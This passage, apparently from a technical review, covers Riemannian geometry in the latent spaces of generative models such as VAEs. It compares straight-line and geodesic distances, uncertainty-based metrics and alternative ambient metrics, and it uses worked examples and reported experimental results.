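Chen and colleagues trained models with two latent dimensions on four datasets and shaded each plot by the magnification factor. The models were importance-weighted autoencoders, a variant of the VAE that draws several latent samples per data point during training. For each dataset they drew the straight line and the geodesic between one pair of points:

| Data | Straight line | Geodesic | Reduction |
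|---|---|---|---|
| Images of a pendulum | 0.827 | 0.538 | 35% |
| Handwritten digits | 74.3 | 62.9 | 15% |
| Joint angles of a robot arm | 1.48 | 0.54 | 64% |
| Human walking | 2.89 | 2.57 | 11% |

The decoded sequences show how the shading is useful, though a single pair of points is little evidence about a whole map. In the walking data, the straight line crossed two areas of high magnification, where the decoded figure jumped from one pose to another. The figure hardly moved elsewhere. The geodesic produced a smooth walk. For the digits, the straight line passed through four classes and the geodesic through two.

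On the digit map, Chen and colleagues drew equidistance lines around two chosen images. Each line joins the latent points that are equally far from the image under the metric. An indicatrix shows this for a small step, while equidistance lines show it for long distances and so reveal which digits are close under the metric. The classes almost touch on this plot, so straight-line distance hardly separates them, but geodesics between similar digits were shorter than those between dissimilar ones. The paper shows this for only the two images and doesn't measure how often digits would be sorted correctly using the new distances.

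The pendulum gave a stricter test because its true geometry is known. Apart from added noise, the 15,000 images differ only in the pendulum's angle, so they form a closed loop. Over 100 pairs, the geodesics averaged 0.319 in length, paths along the encoded data 0.353 and straight lines 0.820. The geodesic lengths rose in proportion to the difference in angle, as expected.

Chen and colleagues got this result only after altering the metric. With little or no alteration, straight lines were shorter than paths along the data. They replaced each singular value s of the metric (its stretching in one direction) with s³/(s² + λ), where the user picks λ. If λ is 1, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.5 and one of 0.1 becomes about 0.001, so the ratio between them grows from 10 to about 500. Moving in directions where the output changes little then adds almost no length to a path. The resulting geodesics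 follow the data, but their lengths no longer measure change in the decoded images.

### Are the learned surfaces nearly flat?

Shao and colleagues first tested their algorithm on 50,000 points from a saddle-shaped surface in three dimensions. The geodesic between two distant points was about 35 per cent shorter than the decoded straight line. They then trained VAEs with 32 latent dimensions on photographs of celebrities' faces and on house numbers from Google Street View. The geodesics in these models were only slightly shorter than the straight lines. Images along the two paths looked much alike, as did the averages of groups of faces computed in the two ways.

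"The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models" concluded that the surfaces, though nonlinear, have surprisingly little curvature, and that straight lines in the latent space are close to geodesics. This would explain why blending two latent points so often produces a plausible face. It would also limit the metric's usefulness for such models, since ordinary distance in the latent space would work nearly as well.

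One piece of evidence is a score for how well distances agree with known groups, equal to 1 minus the share of the total squared distance that lies between members of the same group. For 400 faces in four groups, by hair colour and open or closed mouth, the score was 0.764 with straight-line distances and 0.778 with geodesic ones. For 500 house-number digits in ten groups, it was 0.9021 and 0.9025 respectively.

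These scores are high mainly because the level expected by chance is high. Each face shares its group with 99 of the other 399, so distances unrelated to the groups would score about 0.752. For the digits, the chance level is 0.902. Neither distance separated the digits, so the near-tie between the two distances is not evidence about curvature. For the faces, geodesic distances beat chance by 0.026 and straight-line distances by 0.012. Both margins are small, but the geodesic one is about twice as large.

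A more direct test was whether the distances between points in flat space could match the geodesic distances between the 400 faces. An exact match is impossible if a certain matrix built from the geodesic distances has negative eigenvalues. The matrix did have negative eigenvalues, but they were tiny compared with the positive ones, which suggests low curvature.

Low curvature alone does not make straight latent lines geodesics. The trough is flat in this sense, yet most of its geodesics look curved on the plot. The finding that straight latent lines were nearly shortest is therefore a separate result about the coordinates these VAEs happened to learn. Shao and colleagues warn that they tried one type of network on two image datasets.

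Hauberg replied that the flatness is most likely an artefact of ignoring uncertainty. A smooth mean function interpolates almost linearly across regions without data, so shortest paths cut through them and are nearly straight. He trained an ordinary autoencoder on his circle data, where the true geodesics are arcs, and its geodesics were almost straight. Their lengths still correlated at 0.975 with those of the true arcs, so a good correlation between distances does not prove that a model has recovered the shape of the data.

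He did not repeat the experiment on faces or house numbers, and data on a circle have an obvious hole that a cloud of faces may lack. The pendulum result supports him, though, because it also involves a closed loop and the mean decoder's unaltered metric favoured the short cut. The mean decoder's surface may well be as flat as Shao and colleagues measured, but where there are no data, its shape is only the network's extrapolation.

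### Constraining the path to the data

One can also leave the metric unchanged and require the path to stay near the data. Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues (2025), in *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds*, note that Shao and colleagues treat the whole latent space as meaningful, whereas encoded data often fill only a thin surface within it. To learn where that surface lies, Hartwig and colleagues add random noise to encoded data points and train a network Π to recover the originals. For any latent point z near the data, Π(z) is roughly the average of the encoded points around it, so Π acts as a projection onto the surface. The difference z − Π(z) is close to zero on the surface and grows with distance from it.

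A geodesic is found by minimising the same kind of sum of squared steps, with the constraint that z − Π(z) is zero at every point of the chain. An optimiser enforces this with a penalty that it raises until the points lie on the surface. Initially, half the points are placed at the start of the chain and half at the end, because a straight line between the two might pass far from the data. The length of each step can be measured between decoded outputs, as before, or with any other distance that suits the data.

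The method works with any trained autoencoder and needs no second derivatives of the decoder. Unlike some earlier methods, it doesn't need a grid over the latent space, which becomes unmanageable beyond a few dimensions. Hartwig and colleagues used it with up to 84 dimensions. On motion-capture data with ten latent dimensions, straight lines decoded to figures with shrunken shoulders and limbs passing through each other, while the constrained geodesics gave realistic poses. The method can also continue a path from a given point and direction.

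Learning the projection took about 12 minutes on a toy VAE. Computing a geodesic then took 4 seconds with plain latent distances and 30 seconds with distances between decoded points. The projection is approximate, and its error depends on the amount of noise in training and is larger near the edges of the data. In a test on human body shapes, some geodesics still included shapes with slight self-intersections.

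The constraint applies only to the points of the chain, so a path can jump a gap in a single step. Squaring the step lengths penalises such jumps. On a ring of radius 1, a jump between opposite points has energy 4K in a chain of K steps, while going round the ring has energy at most π², about 9.9, so chains of three or more steps follow the ring. No path between two separate clusters avoids the gap, and with an exact projection the energy of the jump keeps growing as steps are added. The method then gives no stable distance between the clusters, which is often what readers of a latent plot most want to know.

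## Adding uncertainty so that distances respect gaps in the data, 2017 to 2018

Plots of encoded data usually have gaps, and readers want to know how far apart the groups on either side are. A metric computed only from the decoder's mean output measures these distances unreliably, because little or no data constrains that output in the gaps. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore added the decoder's predicted spread, σ(z), to the metric, which lengthens paths through regions where the decoder's uncertainty is high. In 2018 Hauberg explained why a metric without uncertainty goes wrong even under ideal conditions.

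### Teleports and false flatness

Hauberg assumes infinitely many noise-free data points whose true latent positions are known. A smooth regression then recovers the true function, and so the true metric, wherever there are data. In regions without data, the shape of the estimated function depends only on the regression method's bias towards smooth functions.

With a Gaussian kernel, the empty regions become the teleports described earlier, which add almost no length to a path that crosses them. Suppose the decoder returns the origin for most of the hole in a ring of radius 1. Moving from the ring to the origin adds a length of at least 1, and so does moving back, while the rest of the path adds none. If each leg is exactly 1 long, any two points more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees) apart on the ring are closer through the teleport than along the ring.

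Hauberg then added a linear trend to the kernel. The slopes now settle at constant values far from the data, so the metric is constant there and the empty region is flat. Two opposite points on the ring are 2 apart straight across and 3.14 apart along the ring, so the shortest path crosses the hole. On his circle data, this fit gave almost straight geodesics, as the ordinary autoencoder did.

Shortest paths stay on the data only if steps through empty regions are long enough. Hauberg shows that they are if the metric stretches every direction in those regions by a factor of at least the greatest distance between two points on the data surface. For the ring, this factor is 3.14. He calls the bound loose, and for the ring a factor of π/2, about 1.57, is enough, because an arc is never more than π/2 times as long as its chord.

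A deterministic decoder can lengthen distances across gaps in the data only by having steep slopes there, where no data constrain them, which makes it erratic. Training also tends to flatten steep slopes, because the mean decoder of a VAE trains on noisy latent points, and adding noise to a network's inputs acts roughly like a penalty on its squared slopes. If the decoder stays smooth, distances across the gaps come out too short. A probabilistic model can keep its average function smooth while its uncertainty term lengthens steps through the gaps, as in the expected metric that Tosi and colleagues derived for the GP-LVM.

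### The expected metric of a VAE

Arvanitidis and colleagues write the output of a VAE's decoder as

f(z) = μ(z) + σ(z)ε,

where μ and σ are the decoder's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a standard Gaussian random number, drawn separately for each data dimension. With one latent dimension, the slope of output j is μⱼ′ + σⱼ′εⱼ. Squaring it gives μⱼ′² + 2μⱼ′σⱼ′εⱼ + σⱼ′²εⱼ². The average of εⱼ is 0 and the average of εⱼ² is 1, so the average squared slope is μⱼ′² + σⱼ′². Summing over the data dimensions, and repeating the calculation for several latent dimensions, gives the expected metric

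M̄ = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ,

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of μ and σ. The first term is the mean-only metric of the previous section. The second is the same calculation for the standard deviation. Both come straight from the trained decoder, so the metric needs no further learning.

This derivation keeps ε fixed while z moves. A VAE draws fresh noise every time, so its samples are not differentiable in z, and Hauberg notes that one can question whether a pullback metric is valid for them. He interprets the same formula more rigorously by stacking μ(z) and σ(z) into one vector with twice as many entries as a data point. The decoder then traces a smooth surface in that larger space, and M̄ is its pullback metric.

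On this reading, two latent points are far apart if the decoder predicts different averages for them or different amounts of scatter. Suppose two regions decode to the same average in all 100 data dimensions, but the standard deviation σ is 0.1 in one region and 1 in the other. The distance between them is at least 0.9 × √100 = 9. This would surprise a reader who expects distances to reflect only typical data points.

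### What it costs to cross a ring

In the example of the ring of radius 1, let the decoder's mean again reproduce the flat disc inside the ring, and let σ in one data dimension rise from 0.1 everywhere on the ring to 3 in the middle of the hole. Under the mean-only metric, the diameter has length 2 and the half-circle 3.14, so the shortest path goes through the hole. Under the expected metric, the rise and fall in σ each contribute at least 2.9, so the crossing has a length of at least 5.8, or about 6.1 when the 2 units of change in the mean are included. The path along the ring keeps σ at 0.1, so its length is still 3.14 and it is now the shortest.

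If σ rises by more than 1.21, the path around the ring is shorter than any straight crossing. If it rises by less than 0.57, the straight crossing is always shorter. Between these values, the answer depends on where along the crossing σ rises. Extra data dimensions lengthen the crossing, because their rises in σ combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If both data dimensions of the ring have the same σ, the rise and fall together have a length of 8.2.

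The formula contains the slopes of σ but not σ itself, so a plateau of high uncertainty adds nothing to the length of a path. On a larger ring, with a radius of 10, two opposite points are 31.4 apart along the ring and 20 apart across it. If σ climbs to 3 just inside the ring and stays there, the path across has a length of at most 20 + 5.8 = 25.8. The geodesic therefore runs straight through the hole, although the decoder is very unsure of its output for almost the whole distance. Where the mean is constant too, only the changes in σ at the edges of the plateau add length. The expected metric of the GP-LVM behaves differently, because its second term is the uncertainty of the slopes, which stays high in empty space. In the three-dimensional example from the section on magnification maps, each unit step far from the data had length 1.73. At that rate, the 20 units across would have a length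 of about 35, more than the 31.4 along the ring.

Arvanitidis and colleagues write that the variance term will be large wherever the decoder has large variance, so shortest paths tend to avoid uncertain regions. The plateau is a counterexample. Hauberg's 2025 textbook more accurately describes the term as large where σ changes from small to large values, and these places form "walls" around the data. How much the difference matters in practice depends on the network that produces σ.

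### A variance network that rises away from the data

An ordinary network for σ interpolates smoothly across gaps in the data, so a VAE can have low σ throughout a gap. J_σᵀJ_σ then adds almost nothing to the metric there. Hauberg gives the example of two precise temperature readings, one at each pole of the Earth. Interpolating both the temperature and its uncertainty gives a poor prediction for the equator with very high confidence. Arvanitidis and colleagues informally surveyed available VAE implementations and found that they commonly fix σ at 1 everywhere, which makes J_σᵀJ_σ exactly zero.

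Their remedy is to model the precision, β = 1/σ², with a radial basis function (RBF) network:

β(z) = Wv(z) + ζ, with vₖ(z) = exp(−λₖ‖z − cₖ‖²).

Each vₖ equals 1 at its centre cₖ and falls towards 0 with distance. The weights W are positive, and ζ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Far from all centres, every vₖ is close to 0, so the precision falls towards ζ and σ rises towards 1/√ζ. The network therefore predicts high uncertainty in empty regions, whatever values it learns.

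Training has two stages. The first fits the encoder and μ with σ held constant, because a VAE that learns everything together can raise σ instead of improving its reconstructions. In the second stage, the k-means algorithm places the centres among the encoded training points by alternately assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. The width of each bump is set by the average distance between its centre and the points assigned to it, multiplied by a number a that the user picks. Finally, gradient descent fits the weights while keeping them positive.

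A single bump is enough to show what the network does to the metric. Let the average distance to the centre be 0.5 and a = 1, which gives λ = 2. Let W = 100, so that σ is 0.1 at the centre, and ζ = 1/9, so that σ can never exceed 3. The last column is the length that σ alone gives to a short outward step, per unit of latent distance:

| Distance from centre | σ | Slope of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
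| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 2.44 |
| 2.5 | 2.99 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.0002 |

The wall stands between distances of about 1 and 2.5. Beyond it, σ is at its highest and has practically no effect on distances. Setting a = 2 would move the wall twice as far out and make it half as steep, but the length of the climb would still be 2.9.

A much smaller ζ pushes the plateau further away. As long as ζ is negligible, the slope of σ around a single bump is λrσ, where r is the distance from the centre, so σ and its slope grow together. The reading by Arvanitidis and colleagues is right in that range, which probably covers most of what their plots show, since they let ζ tend to zero. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) uses a later variant, called uncertainty regularisation, that has a plateau by design. It blends the decoder's own variance into a large fixed value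 as the distance from the data grows. The paper compares two VAEs with Gaussian decoders trained on images of the digit 1, one with this procedure and one with an ordinary variance network, and reports that the procedure was instrumental in obtaining a sensible geometry.

### The price of a gap between clusters

Every path between two separate clusters has to cross a gap in the data. The expected metric gives this crossing a definite length, an advantage over the constrained paths of Hartwig and colleagues, which do not. However, the length depends heavily on choices that have little to do with the data.

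If two of the bumps from the table have a negligible ζ and centres 4 apart in latent space, σ reaches 3.9 halfway between them, and its rise and fall along the path adds a length of about 7.5 per noisy data dimension. If the centres are 6 apart, σ reaches 573 and the added length is about 1,146. Widening the gap by half therefore makes the distance about 150 times as long. With ζ = 1/9, σ could not exceed 3, so both lengths would be less than 5.8. The distance between well-separated clusters is therefore set by ζ, a constant meant to prevent division by zero.

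The width of the gap is arbitrary. Reparametrisation doesn't change lengths under the pullback metric if μ and σ are relabelled together, but the RBF network measures straight-line distances in whatever latent layout training produced. Refitting it after a swirl like Hauberg's would place the high-uncertainty regions differently. Distances between clusters under this metric can support the claim that a gap exists, but not that one gap is three times as wide as another. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* calls the network a heuristic that works poorly beyond a few latent dimensions, and replaces it with several decoders, which a later section covers.

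### How the walls look on a map

On a latent map shaded by the magnification factor, the walls appear as bright borders around the encoded data. *Variational Autoencoders with Riemannian Brownian Motion Priors* (2020) attributes such borders to the variance network. A wall marks rapid change in the predicted scatter, and the decoded images may be identical on both sides of it. The dark bands on a GTM or on the mean-only maps of Chen and colleagues instead mark rapid change in the decoded output. Separate plots shaded by J_μᵀJ_μ and J_σᵀJ_σ would distinguish the two kinds of change.

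The magnification factor can also fail to show a wall, because a wall lengthens paths that cross it but not paths that run along it. In the single-bump example at distance 1.5, with a mean that neither stretches nor squeezes, the indicatrix has a half-axis of 0.38 across the wall and 1 along it, and the magnification factor is 2.66. If the mean were flat there instead, the determinant of M̄ and the magnification factor would both be zero. The shading would then be as pale as on a teleport, although a unit step outward would still have length 2.47. An indicatrix would show the wall as a very thin ellipse.

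Another pale spot appears exactly halfway between two equal clusters. σ peaks there along the line joining the clusters, so its slope is zero. The centre of the gap therefore looks safe, with a bright border on either side, even though it is uncertain.

Arvanitidis and colleagues shade the map by the magnification factor of the expected metric. An alternative is to compute the magnification factor for each random draw of the decoder and then average, which Hauberg's analysis suggests may be better for integrating over the map. He found no visible difference between the two plots for a GP-LVM fitted to his circle data. For the VAE with the RBF network, they differed considerably and both looked somewhat arbitrary, which he took as a hint that the network does not fit the variance very well.

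### Tests on a circle

Hauberg's circle data, whose true geodesics are arcs, provides a test of whether the added term helps. He drew 200 random angles t, placed a point at (cos t, sin t, cos t · sin t) for each, padded each vector with zeros to 1,000 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Every model used the first two data coordinates of each point as its latent position, so the models differed only in their decoders.

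He compared estimated and correct geodesics in two ways. One is the correlation between their lengths. The other is the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on one curve to the nearest point on the other:

| Decoder | Correlation of lengths | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression without uncertainty | 0.843 | 5.44 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.975 | 2.83 |
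| VAE with an ordinary σ network | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| VAE with the RBF network | 0.983 | 0.79 |
| Gaussian process with uncertainty | 0.997 | 0.86 |

The scale of the last column is unclear, because the lengths of a unit circle's arc and its chord differ by at most about 1, but the ranking is clear. The ordinary VAE did no better than the autoencoder, which has no σ. The improvement came from forcing σ to rise away from the data, not from adding the second term to the metric. The correlations show little of this difference, because a chord grows with its arc and almost any reasonable path between two points gets longer as they move apart.

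A complete ring of points is a favourable case because the RBF centres spread along it, leaving one hole in the middle, and any two points can be joined by a path that stays on the data.

### Paths, random walks and held-out images

In one of several tests on real images, Arvanitidis and colleagues trained a VAE on handwritten zeros and ones. Images decoded along a straight line in the latent space changed abruptly from one digit to the other, while those decoded along the geodesic changed more gradually. A VAE trained on video frames gave similar results.

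They also simulated random walks in the video model's latent space, without the usual box to confine them. At each point the algorithm computes the metric and shortens the random step in every direction that the metric stretches. The walk with equal steps in all directions wandered away from the encoded frames, and its decoded images degraded. The walk under the expected metric stayed among the encoded frames because its steps became tiny at the wall. *Variational Autoencoders with Riemannian Brownian Motion Priors* reports the same behaviour in a related model, apart from rare excursions into regions of low density. The formula suggests that a walk is unlikely to return from such an excursion if it reaches a region where both σ and the mean are flat, because the metric there is close to zero and the steps become very long.

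Arvanitidis and colleagues also compared variance networks by likelihood rather than distance. They trained one encoder and one mean decoder on images of the digits 0 and 1, then fitted two variance networks to them, an ordinary one and an RBF network with 32 centres. On the 10 per cent of images held back from training, the average log-likelihood was −68.25 with the ordinary network and −50.34 with the RBF network (higher is better). The results differ because a VAE's density is a mixture of Gaussians centred on the decoder's outputs for latent points throughout the prior, including those in empty regions. If σ is small in those regions, the model places a lot of probability on poor images, whereas a large σ spreads that probability thinly.

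This supports the RBF network as a model of data, but not necessarily as a measure of distance. Near the data, σ still describes noise uncertainty. Away from the data, it substitutes for model uncertainty, and its size depends on ζ and the shape of the bumps. In an empty region, any large σ gives a high likelihood, and the likelihood is almost the same for a σ of 50 as for one of 500, but the distance across the gap is ten times as long with the larger value.

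Computing time was manageable in two dimensions. In the comparison by Hartwig and colleagues, fitting the RBF network took 21 seconds, far less than the preparation for their own method, and computing geodesics took 45 seconds. They point out that geodesics under an uncertainty metric may still leave the region of the data and typically stay only near it. They also note that the approach requires a VAE whose decoder variance is not fixed.

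### Clustering handwritten digits

The best-known result in *Latent Space Oddity* comes from a clustering experiment. Arvanitidis and colleagues formed three sets of three digits, with 1,000 random images of each digit, and trained a VAE on each set. They divided each set into ten subsets and ran k-means on the latent points, once with straight-line distances and once with geodesic distances. They scored the resulting groups against the true digits using the F-measure, which falls when a group mixes digits or when one digit is spread over several groups. A perfect match scores 100 per cent.

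| Digits | Straight-line distance | Geodesic distance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% | 16.7 |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% | 11.7 |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% | 16.2 |

The gains are far larger than the chance differences between subsets, which had a spread of 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points. These gains make sense because straight-line k-means finds little structure in the round cloud of encoded digits and tends to divide it into similar slices, while the metric lengthens the paths that cross from one digit to another.

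Both runs used the same VAE and latent points, so only the measure of distance differed. The comparison does not show which part of the metric produced the gain, because there is no run with J_μᵀJ_μ alone. Hauberg's circle example suggests that the RBF network matters, but the digits lie close together in a VAE's latent space, and much of the separation may come from the rapid change in the mean at their borders. The reported spread is across different subsets encoded by the same model, and retraining the model could increase it.

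### Geodesic clustering with a different penalty

Yang, Arvanitidis and colleagues (2018), in *Geodesic Clustering in Deep Generative Models*, looked for a faster way to compute the distances. The deep learning software of the time handled the differential equation for geodesics poorly. Yang and colleagues therefore represented each curve by a quadratic function of time, which leaves one free number per latent dimension once the endpoints are fixed, and minimised a sum over points c₀, c₁, … along the curve. Each step from cᵢ to cᵢ₊₁ contributes

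‖μ(cᵢ₊₁) − μ(cᵢ)‖² + ‖σ(cᵢ)‖² + ‖σ(cᵢ₊₁)‖².

This is the average squared distance between two decoded samples when each has its own noise. The noise no longer cancels because it differs between the two ends of a step, so the formula depends on the size of σ, not its slope. Paths that cross a plateau of high uncertainty are therefore long. In this respect, the method fits Arvanitidis and colleagues' interpretation of their metric better than the metric itself does.

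Which path has the lowest energy depends on the number of steps. Cutting a path into more steps shrinks the first term but adds more copies of the noise terms. Take two opposite points on a ring of radius 1, with one noisy data dimension, σ = 0.1 on the ring and a plateau of σ = 0.3 across the hole. With five evenly spaced steps, the straight path across the hole has lower energy than the path around the ring (1.54 against 2.01). With ten steps, the path around the ring has lower energy (1.18 against 2.04). The sum does not converge to a fixed length as the number of steps grows, so the formula does not come from any Riemannian metric. It works as a practical rule that attracts paths to the data. The quadratic curves are also a restriction, since they can bend only one way and cannot follow data that wind back and forth.

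For the variance, Yang and colleagues replaced the round bumps with elongated ones that can follow the shape of a cluster. They then grouped the points with k-medoids, a relative of k-means that uses actual data points as centres and needs only a table of pairwise distances. The share of points in the correct group was:

| Data | Straight-line distance | Geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two interlocking crescents | 0.86 | 1.00 |
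| Artificial elongated clusters | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten 0, 1, 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| T-shirts, sandals, bags | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten D and d | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores come from small samples, with 50 images per class for two classes and 30 per class for three. The gap between 0.93 and 1.00 for clothing is about six images. Yang and colleagues also report a baseline, spectral clustering of the original images, with an accuracy of 0.28 for the three kinds of clothing and 0.48 for D and d. If clusters are matched to labels in the best possible way, accuracy is always at least a third with three groups and at least half with two. The baseline was probably scored with a fixed matching instead, so it is weak evidence of how well the original images can be clustered.

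### What labels can test

Both clustering experiments test distances against classes that people had assigned beforehand. This is a fair test of one use of a latent plot, checking whether points that belong together are close together. Straight-line distances failed it in several of these cases and geodesic distances mostly passed, so two digits merging into one cloud in a plot does not show that the model confuses them.

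Comparing distances with class labels does not test the lengths themselves. A metric that put every pair of images from the same class 1 apart and every other pair 100 apart would score perfectly. But it would not show that a 4 resembles a 9 more than a 0, and it would lose all the variation within each class, such as the slant of a handwritten 1. The exaggerated distance across the gap in the two-bump example pushes distances in this direction, which would also raise the score.

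Scoring a metric against labels can also penalise a correct answer. Some people write a 7 with a bar and others without, and a metric that separates the two forms would score lower for finding a real difference.

The experiments also leave out data that have no clusters. K-means and k-medoids return as many groups as the user requests, and the experiments took that number from the labels. The variance network places its centres by running k-means on the latent points and then raises σ where the points are sparse, so the metric could split a single continuous cloud at a sparse patch. A test on one digit alone, or on artificial data from a single connected shape, would show how often this happens. False splits matter as much as missed gaps to someone who uses a latent plot to look for unknown groups.

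## Changing what the metric measures, 2020 to 2026

The pullback metric inherits the ambient metric, which for images has usually been the straight-line distance between lists of pixel values. This distance is often a poor guide to how different two images look. In a black 28 × 28 image with a white vertical line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the line one pixel sideways changes 40 pixels by 1 each, a distance of √40, or 6.3. Moving it ten pixels sideways also gives 6.3, while erasing it gives 4.5. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.2 gives 5.6, more than erasing the line. A strip of high magnification on a map of handwritten digits may therefore mark a place where strokes merely shift.

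Adding the decoder's spread σ to the metric does not solve this problem, because σ is also in pixel units. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers tried three remedies: replacing the ambient metric, measuring distances between the decoder's output distributions, and building metrics without the decoder's Jacobian.

### Choosing the ambient metric

Arvanitidis, Hauberg and Schölkopf (2020), in *Geometrically Enriched Latent Spaces*, let the ambient metric vary from place to place in the data space. If M_X(x) is the chosen metric at the data point x, the pullback metric becomes

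M(z) = J(z)ᵀ M_X(f(z)) J(z).

Their simplest metric is M_X(x) = I / (αh(x) + ε), where I is the identity matrix, α and ε are positive constants, and h is a function close to 1 near the data and close to 0 far from them. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying I is about 1 near the data and 100 far away. Since lengths grow with the square root of this factor, a step far from the data is ten times as long as under plain pixel distance. To keep paths away from particular images, one instead uses M_X(x) = (αh(x) + ε)I, with h high around those images.

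The recipe's ambient metric multiplies the length of every step, so a path gets longer all the way across a wide empty region, whereas the VAE's expected metric adds length only where σ changes. On the ring of radius 10 from the previous section, the path around was 31.4 long and the path across was 20. A tenfold stretch throughout the hole lengthens the path across to about 200.

Multiplying distances by a larger factor does not help where the decoder's output is constant, because distances there are zero. For decoders without a σ, Arvanitidis and colleagues add a linear function of z to the network's output, along the directions in which the data vary most. Far from the origin, a network with bounded activation functions levels off, and the linear part keeps moving the output away from the data. In a hole surrounded by data, however, the network can still cancel the linear part.

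They tested the idea on a VAE with two latent dimensions, trained on the digits 0 to 3. The function h works poorly with distances between whole images, so they defined the ambient metric on ten summary numbers per image. With plain distance, the geodesic followed the data. A metric built from labels that put 0, 1 and 3 in one class made the geodesic go around the region of 2s. Another metric drew it towards three chosen images, and a third pushed it away from them. They reported plots and decoded images, but no scores.

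Another test used a ready-made generator of celebrity faces, with a metric that penalised blond hair. According to a classifier trained to recognise blond hair, the straight line and the ordinary geodesic both passed through blond faces, while the new path avoided them. The paper also shows a path from a metric that favours blond hair.

Both paths reflect a preference the analyst put in, so neither is a discovery about faces. Arvanitidis and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate findings by changing the ambient metric without the audience noticing, and compare this to results that depend too much on how the data were preprocessed. Pixel distance is also a choice of metric, so a plot that uses it needs to disclose that too.

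### A ruler from a vision network

An ambient metric can also come from a neural network trained to recognise images. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues applied such a metric to counterfactual images in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (January 2026). A counterfactual explains a classifier's decision by showing a similar image that the classifier would label differently, such as a cat altered just enough to count as a dog. The usual method searches for an image that gets the new label and is close to the original. If closeness means pixel distance, the search may return an adversarial example, which has tiny changes that fool the classifier but mean nothing to a person.

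Zaher and colleagues measure closeness with a robust network, one trained to resist such changes. Let hₖ(x) be the activations of its layer k for image x, Nₖ their number and Jₖ their Jacobian. The ambient metric is

G(x) = Σₖ (1/Nₖ) JₖᵀJₖ.

A step in the data space is long if it changes these activations a lot. The algorithm doesn't need to compute the Jacobians. It decodes a chain of latent points, as Shao and colleagues did, passes the images through the robust network and adds up the squared differences between the activations of neighbouring images.

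The search first finds a geodesic from the original image to an arbitrary real image of the target class, with both ends fixed. It then frees the far end and gradually gives more weight to the classifier's loss. At intervals it cuts the path back to the point nearest the original that has the target label. The decoders were StyleGAN generators, which are trained without an encoder, so Zaher and colleagues trained encoders afterwards. The images showed animals, human faces and plant leaves.

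Interpolation between pairs of images, judged by eye, gave the cleanest comparison of metrics because only the metric changed. Straight latent lines produced warped images of ambiguous class, and geodesics under pixel distance blended features that did not belong together. Using activations from an ordinary vision network improved the content but left fading and abrupt changes, while using the robust network's activations gave smooth transitions.

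For the counterfactuals, Zaher and colleagues report distances from the original image under several rulers. These are the averages for animals, where lower is better and only numbers in the same column are comparable:

| Search method | Pixel distance | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel penalty, ordinary latent steps (REVISE) | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 |
| No distance penalty, ordinary latent steps (VSGD) | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 |
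| Steps corrected by the pixel pullback metric (RSGD) | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 |
| Steps corrected by the classifier's own features (RSGD-C) | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 |
| Robust geodesic | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The ranking of the methods depends on how distance is measured. REVISE ranks first on pixel distance, which it minimises directly, but second to last on both network-based distances. It also changes the classifier's label most often, in 98 per cent of cases compared with 95 per cent for the robust geodesic, so success at changing the label does not separate good counterfactuals from adversarial ones.

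The two networks in the table are not those used in the search, which makes the test fairer. However, the robust network still belongs to the same family as the distance measure being optimised, and the new method's lead is much smaller under the ordinary network (0.53 against 0.65). Unlike its rivals, the new method also starts from a real image of the target class and optimises a whole path, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from the metric alone.

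### Distances between distributions

Data such as words, yes-or-no answers or protein sequences have no natural pixel distance. For these, a VAE's decoder outputs probabilities, and the formula for the expected metric, which assumes Gaussian noise, does not apply. *Pulling back information geometry* solves this by treating the decoder as a function h from latent points to the parameters of a probability distribution. The Fisher-Rao metric measures how easily data could tell two nearby distributions apart. If I_F is its matrix for the chosen family of distributions, the latent metric is

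M(z) = J_h(z)ᵀ I_F(h(z)) J_h(z).

For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the matrix has diagonal entries 1/σ² and 2/σ² and zeros elsewhere. With one latent dimension and D independent data dimensions, the metric is therefore

M = Σⱼ (μⱼ′² + 2σⱼ′²) / σⱼ².

The expected metric for the VAE has the sum of μⱼ′² + σⱼ′² instead. Dividing by σⱼ² removes the dependence on units shown in the trough example, because switching from millimetres to tenths of a millimetre multiplies μⱼ′, σⱼ′ and σⱼ by ten. But it also makes the metric depend strongly on the estimated noise. Halving σ everywhere doubles the length due to changes in the mean but doesn't affect the length due to changes in σ.

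With one data dimension and a mean of slope 1, the mean term of the Fisher-Rao metric is 100 where σ = 0.1 and 1 where σ = 1, so the same change in the output is ten times as long where the decoder is more precise. Raising σ from 0.1 to 3 adds a length of √2 ln 30, about 4.8, compared with 2.9 under the expected metric. Raising it from 3 to 90, another factor of 30, adds the same 4.8, compared with 87 under the expected metric. The Fisher-Rao metric thus reduces the enormous distances between separate clusters that a tiny constant ζ can produce, because they now grow only with the logarithm of σ.

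Its treatment of empty regions is less reassuring. Suppose the decoder fills the hole in the previous section's ring of radius 1 with a flat disc, and σ rises steadily in both data dimensions from 0.1 on the ring to 3 at the centre. The expected metric keeps geodesics on the ring. Under the Fisher-Rao metric, the half-circle has length 31.4, because the decoder is precise there, and the straight crossing only 13.8, so the shortest path leaves the data. σ would have to reach about 250 at the centre to make the two paths equally long. It is therefore important that the decoders in *Pulling back information geometry* are designed so that σ grows without limit away from the data.

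### Computing the metric from a divergence

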